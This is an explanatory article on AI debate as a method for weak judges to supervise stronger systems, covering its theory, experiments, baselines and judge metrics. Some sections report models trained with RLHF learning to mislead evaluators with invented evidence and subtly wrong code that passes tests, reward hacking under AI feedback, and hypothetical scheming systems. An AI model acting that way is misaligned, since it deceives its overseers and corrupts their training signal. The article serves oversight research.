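# AI debate: can a non-expert judge find the right answer by watching two stronger systems argue?

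## The problem debate is meant to solve, and how a debate runs

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that a judge who could not check an answer alone could still tell which side had the better case, much as a jury must when expert witnesses disagree. Researchers have since tried it on reading comprehension, mathematics, code and scientific claims, with mixed results.

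Mathematics offers a recent example of this difficulty. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, covering 372 unsolved problems, and withdrew three for errors less than a day later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Another 14 proofs needed repairs within the week (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). About 42% of the results came with a complete certificate in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A mathematician who wants to build on one of the other results has to find another way to decide whether to accept it.

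When an answer comes with a certificate that a computer can check, nobody needs to follow the argument. In November 2026, the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge released an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis as millions of lines of Lean. People can hardly read it, yet *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in the proof the day after its release. No comparable check exists for a business plan or medical advice. Even in mathematics, someone must confirm that the formal statement is the one people care about, and nobody had yet done that for the OpenAI results when Leech and colleagues wrote.

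### Approval and correctness

The difficulty grows when the person's decision also trains the system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then pushes the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Because the ratings are used as a proxy for correctness, training rewards wrong outputs that people tend to approve.

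Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training. People had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but correctness barely changed. The evaluators also became worse at spotting errors. Under one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

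Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The question-answering model learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. For the programming task, the researchers had observed that people checking code wrote two or three simple tests each, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. It learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the evaluators' tests and were harder to read. The models had only about seven billion parameters and the evaluators were in a hurry, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems, but the same problem can arise with any evaluator whose mistakes follow a pattern.

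The same pattern can appear when the evaluator is a model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model's verdicts supply the reward used to train another. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems with a smaller Gemini model as the sole evaluator. After an early improvement, the share of correct final answers fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers detected the fall using an answer key that played no part in training, without which the rising reward would have looked like success.

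Scalable oversight means methods by which a less capable supervisor can correctly evaluate a more capable system. Amodei and colleagues' 2016 definition focused on making good use of scarce human attention, while Bowman and colleagues' 2022 definition focused on systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Both definitions appear in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, combine the two concerns by requiring the supervisor to give accurate feedback during training despite limited skill and time.

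*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists debate among the techniques worth studying but warns that it might not scale to superhuman systems. Debate remains a research proposal. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using a debate protocol in production.

### One debate, step by step

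Some people already use an informal version of debate. The mathematician Najib Idrissi gives a promising AI argument to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. Idrissi (2026) writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that the models' agreement does not settle whether the argument is right, but their objections often save him time. A formal debate adds rules, an opponent with a stake in the outcome, and a verdict.

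Under the original rules, both debaters receive the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner. The judge can simply be told to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a person who asks where to go on vacation. The first debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the second, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would probably choose it. Alice then objects that the person's passport will not arrive in time. Alaska now looks right, until Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they no longer believe another statement could change the judge's mind. It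 should not end just because the judge feels certain, since the judge might have felt certain of Bali after Bob's first answer and of Alaska one statement later.

The debaters follow a single line of disagreement down to something the judge can assess, here the speed of a passport office. They leave out points that would come up in an ordinary conversation, such as the beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. Why one line might be enough to stand in for all the others is a matter of theory. A debater also can't change its answer. If Alice had responded to Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. The rule makes sense as an incentive, since a debater that loses this way learns to open with Hawaii next time. But someone with only one holiday to book may care less about which answer each debater gave first than about finding the best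 destination.

#### Who takes which side

In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead. They take a question with a known answer, give one debater the correct option and the other an incorrect one, and count how often the judge picks correctly. The debater with the correct answer is called the honest debater and its opponent the dishonest debater, whatever either system's motives. Irving and colleagues also assigned the sides in their first experiment. They reasoned that if the honest side can beat any liar, a debater trained to win would end up honest.

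Other designs give debaters some choice over which side to argue. In the "open debate" of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other has to oppose it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes a solution and a critic decides whether to agree with it, so both can be right and both can win, unlike in the original contest.

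#### Turns, transcript and verdict

When debaters alternate, the second speaker can answer the first speaker's last point without facing a reply. As one remedy, Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous turns, in which each debater writes its statement having seen only the earlier rounds. It is unclear how much the speaking order matters. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between the two arrangements, though other researchers have found judges leaning towards the second speaker.

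Because of that second finding, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses simultaneous turns in a set-up that is otherwise fairly typical of recent work. The questions cover ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft. One debater might argue that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight, and the other that it merely supported exploratory research. Both debaters are copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each gets three turns and is told to stay within 100 words a turn. The judge picks a statement and gives a confidence from 0 to 100 before reading the transcript, then picks and rates again afterward. Asking beforehand lets the researchers separate what the debate changed from what the judge already believed.

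The transcript contains only the arguments that the debaters make public. Current models often reason at length before they write, and the judge did not see that reasoning in Google DeepMind's 2024 and 2026 experiments.

Training the debaters requires turning the verdict into a number. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge model voted eight times on each debate. If six votes went to the system that had proposed the solution, it received 0.75 and its critic 0.25. The two rewards always add up to one, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. This is equivalent to a zero-sum game, because subtracting a half from each reward makes them add up to zero without changing how best to play. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seemed honest, but saw that two systems with a shared interest could settle on the same consistent falsehood, and neither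 would have a reason to expose it.

### Training a system and settling one case

Debate began as a training method. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes it as a way to get a training signal for complex goals. During training, a model that has learned to predict people's verdicts can judge most of the debates in their place. After training, the system can answer without a debate. Someone who asks it about a holiday then gets an answer without a transcript, and has to rely on whatever behavior the training debates rewarded.

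A debate can also help someone decide whether to act on a single proposal. For example, a laboratory director might have two systems argue for and against an AI-written research plan before approving it. In this use, the debate produces only a transcript and a verdict, and the debaters may never have been trained on debate.

A judge can be accurate enough for training but not for a single important decision. Suppose a judge picks the correct side 60% of the time and errs at random. Over thousands of training debates, defending the correct answer earns an average of 0.6 and defending the wrong one 0.4, so training still favours correct answers. But the director who relies on that judge once has a 40% chance of siding with the wrong debater. Buhl and colleagues similarly distinguish low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage, from high-stakes ones, where a few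 could be disastrous. Their case for debate training mainly concerns low-stakes settings.

But the arithmetic depends on the judge's errors being random. If the judge reliably falls for a certain kind of wrong answer, more training makes the problem worse, because the debaters learn to argue for that kind of answer. A one-off debate between systems that have never trained against this judge is less exposed to the problem, but a model can still pick up persuasive habits in other training.

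The distinction also affects how to read the experiments. Most of them prompt existing models to debate, without any training, and measure whether the judge was right. Kenton and colleagues did this in their 2024 study. They treated it as a proxy for training but warned that it gave little evidence about what trained debaters would do. Results like these bear more directly on the director's decision than on the training method that motivated them.

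For either use, the judge's accuracy after a debate means little without a baseline. One baseline is consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer unopposed. Another is direct answering, in which the judge answers with no help from debaters or an adviser.

### A different method with the same name

Researchers also use "debate", or more often "multi-agent debate", for a method that has no judge. In the usual form, as described in *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), several models answer a question independently, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds, and then take a majority vote. The models are not assigned sides to defend, and one model's success does not count against another.

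The discussion itself seems to contribute little. Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a small Qwen model. Average accuracy was 72.1% for one model alone, 73.8% for the best discussion format, and 76.9% for a vote on the first answers with no discussion. In their mathematical account, each model treats its peers' answers as extra evidence, and its belief in the correct answer may rise or fall in a given round but stays the same on average.

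*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tests 23 models with the amount of generated text held fixed. Discussion did better than a single answer on most tasks but never better than a vote over nine independent answers from the same model, and on commonsense questions it did 2.3 points worse.

Such findings have little bearing on judged debate, though people sometimes cite them as evidence against debate in general. They concern whether a group of roughly equal models can improve its own answer by talking. A judged debate could succeed even if neither debater learned anything from the other, as long as the judge, who knew less than both, reached the right answer.

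## Why the honest debater is supposed to win

The hope for debate rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They add that only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the honest debater's advantage with a guessing game. Two people see a photograph of a cat, and a judge who can't see it has to decide whether it shows a cat or a dog. Alice honestly argues for a cat. She marks a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob has to argue for a dog, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs a second lie to protect the first, and both have to fit the rest of the picture. Each player may show the judge one pixel, and Alice can save hers until Bob makes a claim that a single pixel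 disproves. The researchers played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, but they left formal tests to later work.

The rules also help Alice because she only has to expose a flaw in one of Bob's arguments. In competitive debates between people, by contrast, speakers lose marks for leaving any argument unanswered, so each side benefits from making many arguments.

Irving and colleagues hope that, if lying is harder, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from later the same year (2018), treats the greater difficulty of lying as debate's central assumption. It raises the questions of whether that assumption holds for statements that people can't easily fact-check, and whether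 people could judge accurately if the debaters were better at persuasion and deception than the people judging them.

### What a quick judge can decide

To make the claim precise, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that can do only quick checks, meaning ones that run in polynomial time. The number of steps in such a check grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The researchers then ask which yes-or-no problems this judge can decide with different kinds of help.

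Without help, the judge can decide the problems in a class called P. An adviser who supplies evidence extends this to NP, the class of problems where a "yes" has evidence that the judge can check quickly. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every possible group, but if an adviser names the 300 people, the judge only has to look up 44,850 friendships.

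Now suppose Alice claims that the largest such group has exactly 300 members. Naming a group of 300 doesn't rule out a larger one, and nobody knows of any short piece of evidence that always would. An opponent gets round the problem. Alice names her 300 people, and Bob tries to name 301. If Bob never misses anything and still can't do it, Alice is right. In symbols, her claim about the question *q* is true if

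∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

which means that Alice has a move *x* such that, whatever *y* Bob replies, the judge's check *H* comes out in her favour.

Each further pair of turns adds another "there is a move such that, for every reply". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, meaning no faster than a fixed power of it, then with perfect debaters the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

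Go also gives the intuition for the proof. Whether a position is winning depends on a tree of moves and replies far too large for anyone to examine. But if two perfect players play on from that position, a novice can count the final score and learn who was winning when they began. A debate likewise follows one path through the tree of possible arguments, and the judge examines only the end of that path.

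Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP and that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved either. On 3 December 2026, Fortnow wrote that he did not expect to see in his lifetime a proof that P and NP differ. So nobody has proved that the debaters let a quick judge decide anything it could not decide alone.

The underlying mathematics is older than AI debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of all-powerful provers convincing a polynomial-time checker back to 1981 work on "alternating Turing machines". Irving and colleagues call their theorem an analogy, since they don't expect any practical system to solve all of PSPACE. They value it because it suggests that the judge's weakness need not, in principle, limit what the debaters can safely be trained to do.

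### Following one false claim to the end

Their worked example is counting prime numbers, and a small version shows the mechanism. Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, but there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to her total. Bob picks the half he says she miscounted. They repeat this until a single number is left.

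| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 15 |

The judge checks four small sums and then checks whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Hiding the extra prime somewhere else would not have saved her, because two counts that add up to a false total can't both be true, and Bob could always have followed a false one. If Alice had given the true count, six, and split it truthfully each time, Bob could not have won. For the numbers up to 2^100, which has 31 digits, the same game takes 100 splits and still ends with a single number.

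The judge never looks at the numbers from 1 to 8. It accepts Alice's count there because Bob, who would have gained by exposing an error, didn't challenge it. The verdict therefore depends on how well both debaters argue. If Bob had challenged the count for 1 to 8, which was right, Alice could have won with a false total. Alice could also lose after starting with the correct total of six if she carelessly split it into five and one.

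The same halving works for a long simulation. Alice states the results at the halfway point and at the end, and Bob says which half contains the error. But this fails when the steps involve chance, because Alice could choose a series of coin flips that are each plausible but together lead to an almost impossible result. The original rules could also require exponentially many steps of work from the honest side. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later introduced rules that allow for chance and reduce that work.

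Debate works here largely because Alice's intermediate counts commit her to claims that Bob can attack. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simpler game without such commitments, in which each turn reveals one basic fact and the judge updates its belief. The truth wins that game if each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact, but if the question depends on even one more fact than a debater can reveal, the verdict can be as wrong as possible.

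Suppose the question is whether 100 statements are all true, and they are. In Kovařík and Carey's game, the honest debater has to reveal all 100, while the opponent only has to talk about something else. If the rules instead make the opponent name the statement that is supposedly false, the judge only has to check that one. Now suppose the question is whether the number of true statements is odd. If the statements are revealed one at a time, each one can flip the answer, including the last. But if Alice has to say "odd" or "even" for each half of the list, Bob can keep choosing the half she got wrong until one statement is left to check, just as he did with the primes. Kovařík and Carey suggest that binding, high-level claims seem critical to the success of debate, and they list them among the things their model leaves out.

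### How much the judge has to read

A polynomial amount of checking could still be far too much for a person. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore count how many bits of the question and the debate the judge has to read. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that is always enough.

One of their results concerns circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and puts out one; an AND gate, for example, puts out 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Suppose that a circuit with *s* gates works out the answer to a question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and that Alice is arguing for no. The debate then has three steps:

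1. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob either accepts her list or gives the number of one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. If Alice's own list ends in a 1, he can simply point to the last gate.
3. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂(*s*) bits, and then three more bits: the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs.

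The judge therefore reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. For a circuit with 2^20 gates (about a million), that is at most 23 bits. A circuit about a thousand times larger would require only ten more bits.

Bob can always win if the right answer is yes. Computing every gate correctly from its inputs would give a final output of 1, so Alice can only reach 0 by getting at least one gate wrong, and Bob can point to that gate. If the right answer is no, Alice can write down the true values, and Bob will have no error to point to.

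The result assumes that both debaters are all-powerful, so Alice can compute every gate and Bob can find any error. It also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that everyone knows the circuit, because the judge has to know what kind of gate Bob is pointing to. The 23 bits don't include the work of the debaters, one of whom has to write down more than a million values. Many of the questions for which people want debate, such as whether a research plan is sound, have no known circuit.

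Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to essentially all of PSPACE, with the judge reading a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length. They conclude that the judge needs to read only around 20 bits for a question a million bits long. That is close to the minimum for a problem whose answer can depend on every bit of the question. However, their general theorem allows some multiple of the logarithm that varies from problem to problem, so the judge might have to read several times as many. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues had earlier proved, in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995), that a judge who flips coins can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE while reading a fixed number of bits of the debate, however long it runs. That number doesn't include the bits of the question.

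Whether debates between real language models need so little reading is one of the open problems in the 2026 paper.

### The handwritten-digit experiment

In 2018, language models were too weak to hold a useful debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, which was hidden from the judge. One debater named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one. They then took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, four or six in total. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but the dishonest debater could choose misleading ones. The judge was a small neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random pixels. It picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely.

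A search program, not a trained model, played the debaters. It chose each pixel after trying 10,000 continuations against the judge itself, to approximate the best possible play. The researchers also gave the dishonest side an advantage by playing out all nine wrong digits for each image and counting a win for that side if any succeeded.

| Pixels the judge saw | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
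|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The main result is the rise from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. But the judge chose among ten digits in the first column and only two in the last. The middle column is a closer comparison with the first, because the judge again considered all ten digits and any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar. There the gains were 15.0 and 11.5 percentage points. Making the liar commit to one digit added the rest, about half of the total gain with six pixels and more than two thirds with four.

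Commitment also made the speaking order matter less. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time when it went first and 68.4% when it went second. With commitment, it won 83.8% and 86.7% of the time. This pattern fits a rule of thumb suggested by Kovařík and Carey, that if reversing the order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

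Most of the lies that still worked involved an 8 or a 9. The judge would accept a 5 as an 8, for example, or a 4 as a 9. This was probably a side effect of the rules, which let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the handwriting. The honest debater couldn't refute an 8 in the natural way, by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

The experiment showed that a contest over evidence can help a judge who sees very little of it. But the comparison was with randomly chosen pixels, so a single honest helper choosing the pixels might have done just as well.

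### The premises

To get from circuits and digits to a person judging a real question, the argument needs five premises.

1. The judge decides the final small question correctly. In the prime-counting game, this means knowing whether 15 is prime. People are less dependable, partly because they tend to accept arguments for things they already believe. The last question may also involve unfamiliar ideas. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to whether one statement about "functors" follows from three others. Someone who has never heard of a functor might still be able to check the logic, but the researchers expected readers to feel uneasy about relying on that.

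2. The honest debater can find the flaw. Bob knew which half of each range Alice had miscounted. The theorem guarantees this by giving the debaters unlimited computing power, whereas a real debater may know that an argument is wrong somewhere without being able to say where.

3. The claim breaks into sub-claims that the judge can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay on the theory of debate, gives the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. One step is to decide whether a particular study has clear methodological flaws, which a human expert can do. But an AI system might reach an answer by a short route that turns into an impossibly long one when every step has to make sense to a person. Some conclusions also depend on weighing many pieces of evidence together, and it isn't clear that a dispute about the overall balance can always be narrowed down to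 one piece.

4. Training actually produces honest play. Honesty may be the best strategy without being the one that training finds. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to rebut lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to the first one that starts lying again. They also had no solid argument that debaters who play almost perfectly would be almost honest.

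5. A correct verdict is enough for the decision at hand. The judge learns which of two answers is better, and both may be bad. Alaska can be a better choice than Bali for someone who can't afford either. Similarly, a laboratory director may learn, correctly, that a research plan has no statistical errors and still not know whether the experiment could hurt someone.

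## What debate should be compared with

Researchers mostly compare debate with direct answering or with one of three forms of consultancy.

| Comparison | What the judge gets | What it would mean if debate did better |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The question and the possible answers | The debate told the judge something useful |
| Assigned consultancy | One adviser's case for an answer that is wrong half the time | Hearing both sides beats hearing one side picked at random |
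| Two independent consultants | A case for each answer, neither written in reply to the other | The debaters' replies to each other helped |
| Open consultancy | One adviser's case for the answer it chose | Debate beats asking a capable system for its own answer |

Direct answering is easy to beat when the debaters have information the judge lacks. If the judge has never seen a story, almost any relevant quotation from it should help. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that the judge has less information when answering alone than when reading a debate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also ran a tougher version, in which the judge reads the whole text and then answers alone. Elasky and colleagues ask the judge to accept or reject a proposed solution, so their nearest equivalent to direct answering is a judge who sees the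 problem and the solution but no arguments.

Assigned consultancy comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The experimenters pick one of two answers at random, and the consultant must defend it. The judge questions the consultant between statements and decides when to stop. A consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge can get as much argument per round as in a debate.

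*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) separates several differences between debate and assigned consultancy. The judge, a language model, read arguments about a story it could not see. It was right 68% of the time with one assigned consultant. Accuracy was 72% when it rated a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers averaged the two ratings. It rose to 75% when the judge saw both cases side by side, and to 77% with debate. Seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate therefore came from hearing both sides. The other two may not be due to the debaters' replies to each other, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not.

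Open consultancy has two meanings. Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposed training the adviser to be as convincing as possible and then taking whichever answer it chooses as final. Kenton and colleagues left out that training and let the judge give the verdict. They reused the assigned consultancies in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the one it would have chosen itself, rather than generating new conversations.

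### Measuring the judge

Accuracy is the share of questions the judge gets right. If the judge states probabilities, a verdict usually counts as right when the correct answer gets more than 50%, so a judge who gives it 51% scores the same as one who gives it 99%.

A judge is well calibrated if the answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. This matters for training because the judge's stated probability can serve directly as the reward. Michael and colleagues encouraged calibration with a score equal to the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Before that penalty, a judge who says 50% scores −1. Saying 80% scores −0.32 if right and −2.32 if wrong, while being 99% sure of the wrong answer scores −6.64. On average, judges score best by reporting what they really believe. Another common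 measure, the Brier score, averages the squared errors in the stated probabilities, so lower is better.

False acceptance is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer does more damage in training than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while a rejected right answer only goes unrewarded.

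Accuracy can hide false acceptance when most answers are right. If 90 of 100 proposed answers are correct, a judge who accepts everything is 90% accurate but accepts all 10 wrong answers. A judge who checks the answers can reject more of the wrong ones and still be less accurate, because it sometimes rejects good answers by mistake.

| | Accepts everything | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
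| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The judge who checks nothing has the higher accuracy. Elasky and colleagues avoid this problem by using macro-F1, the plain average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". The F1 for "correct" combines the share of answers the judge called correct that really were correct with the share of correct answers the judge recognised, and it is low if either share is low. The F1 for "incorrect" is calculated the same way. The judge who accepts everything gets 0.95 for "correct" but zero for "incorrect", because they never use that verdict.

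### The objection to assigned consultancy

Roger objects that an adviser who must argue for the wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline for debate. Nobody would consult such an adviser if a better one were available, and current models usually choose the right answer when allowed to. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, advisers who could choose which answer to defend chose correctly on 88% of the questions about a text that the judge could not see, and on 84% of those where the adviser and judge saw the same written material.

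A judge's accuracy depends heavily on this rate. If the adviser is right with probability *q*, and the judge accepts a share *a* of its right answers and a share *f* of its wrong ones, then

accuracy = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *f*).

A judge who always defers has *a* = *f* = 1, so accuracy is simply *q*.

| Judge | Adviser right 50% of the time | Adviser right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 50% | 90% |
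| Accepts 90% of right answers, 50% of wrong ones | 70% | 86% |

The second judge has some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Compared with always believing the adviser, using this ability raises the judge's accuracy by 20 points with the assigned adviser but lowers it by four with the better one, who gives nine right answers for every wrong one. To improve on the better adviser's accuracy, the judge would have to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If debate brought the judge to 80%, it would beat assigned consultancy by ten points, but believing the better adviser would score 90%. Beating assigned consultancy therefore does not show that debate beats deference.

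Roger was thinking of systems that might be scheming, meaning secretly working against the people overseeing them. Suppose such a system can choose its own answer and training rewards it for convincing the judge. If the best case for the truth is more convincing than the best case for a falsehood, the system gets the most reward by choosing the truth, whatever its motives.

In one of Roger's examples, the judge reads only Spanish and experts must support their answers with quotations. The judge can tell who is right when the quotations are in Spanish and has to guess otherwise, so if few are in Spanish, debate does barely better than a coin flip. An adviser who doesn't know about the judge's limitation does best by always defending the correct answer, in case the judge can follow the text. The adviser therefore always chooses the right answer, even though the judge usually can't tell that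 it's right.

A researcher from the consultancy experiments replied to Roger's post that debate training could work the same way, since a model trained by debate would also learn to choose the answer it expected to win with. Roger agreed. On this view, open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the model picks its side.

The reply also defended the rule that the adviser is assigned the wrong answer 50% of the time. A judge who knows that an adviser is right 90% of the time can score 90% by always accepting its answer, which makes the benefit of any supervision method hard to see. At 50%, the judge can rely only on the arguments. Michael and colleagues had given another reason when they introduced the design as a worst case of RLHF. It lets researchers study a misleading adviser before training produces one by itself.

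This is a good reason to keep the design. The 90% in the example is one adviser's rate on questions whose answers somebody already knows. Nobody can measure that rate on the questions for which people want debate, and a deceptive system could pass every test while still giving wrong answers where it mattered. Another commenter on Roger's post objected that truth may have no advantage when only one side speaks. A non-expert who accepts a proof that √3 is irrational might also accept an equally fluent proof that it is rational. If falsehoods were easier to argue for, a deceptive adviser would always choose them. Roger conceded that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable systems, but thought it unclear when and on which tasks the difference would begin to matter.

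Comparing debate with assigned consultancy tests whether a judge can resist a wrong adviser, while comparing it with open consultancy tests whether debate is worth the extra effort given the advisers people actually have. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest a measure that does not depend on how often the adviser is right. Suppose the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the adviser defends it, and gives the false answer 0.6 when the adviser defends that one. The adviser's advantage from telling the truth is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. If the judge believes whatever the adviser says, the advantage is zero, however accurate the adviser is. Researchers still have to produce the dishonest side by telling a current model to argue for a false answer, which may be a poor imitation of a system that deceives without being told to.

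### How people use an adviser that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied whether people in practice do better than they would by deferring to the model. They first reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the model had helped, but on the factual exam questions, longer conversations went with worse results. People took an average of 4.5 turns when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and they did best when they never consulted the model.

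Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Suppose someone knows 30 answers out of 100, and a model is right 75% of the time whether or not that person knows the answer. If the person answers those 30 and copies the model on the other 70, they get about 82 right. That is better than either could do alone, even though nobody has checked the model's answers. The gain over the model alone disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The reanalysis can't prove that people did this, since they may have talked longer about harder questions. The pattern was absent from the questions about long stories. Participants had no time to read those stories in full, so they could rarely answer from their own knowledge.

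The researchers then ran a preliminary experiment with participants who knew little about the subjects. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants could chat with a GPT-3.5 model, which answered 75% of the questions correctly when asked directly. Half the participants first read a "one-turn debate", which consisted of the model's argument for each answer. Neither argument included a rebuttal of the other, so the format was closer to two independent consultants than to a full debate.

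According to the extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people were right 55% of the time before they had any help. Chatting with the model brought them to 69%, significantly below what the model scored alone. Those who also saw the two arguments reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. But seeing the arguments had no significant overall benefit.

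An exploratory analysis found that the arguments helped on the questions the model got wrong. Readers of both arguments still had worse Brier scores, 0.376 against 0.329. They were less confident in the model's answers, which worsened their scores on the three in four questions it got right. This is the same trade-off as in the arithmetic above, and whether it is worth making depends on how much harm accepting a wrong answer does.

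Participants in the main study had far more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, in similar subjects, over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers stated their initial confidence, read an answer from GPT-4, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes without AI. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right; it was right 75% of the time. Half of them also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

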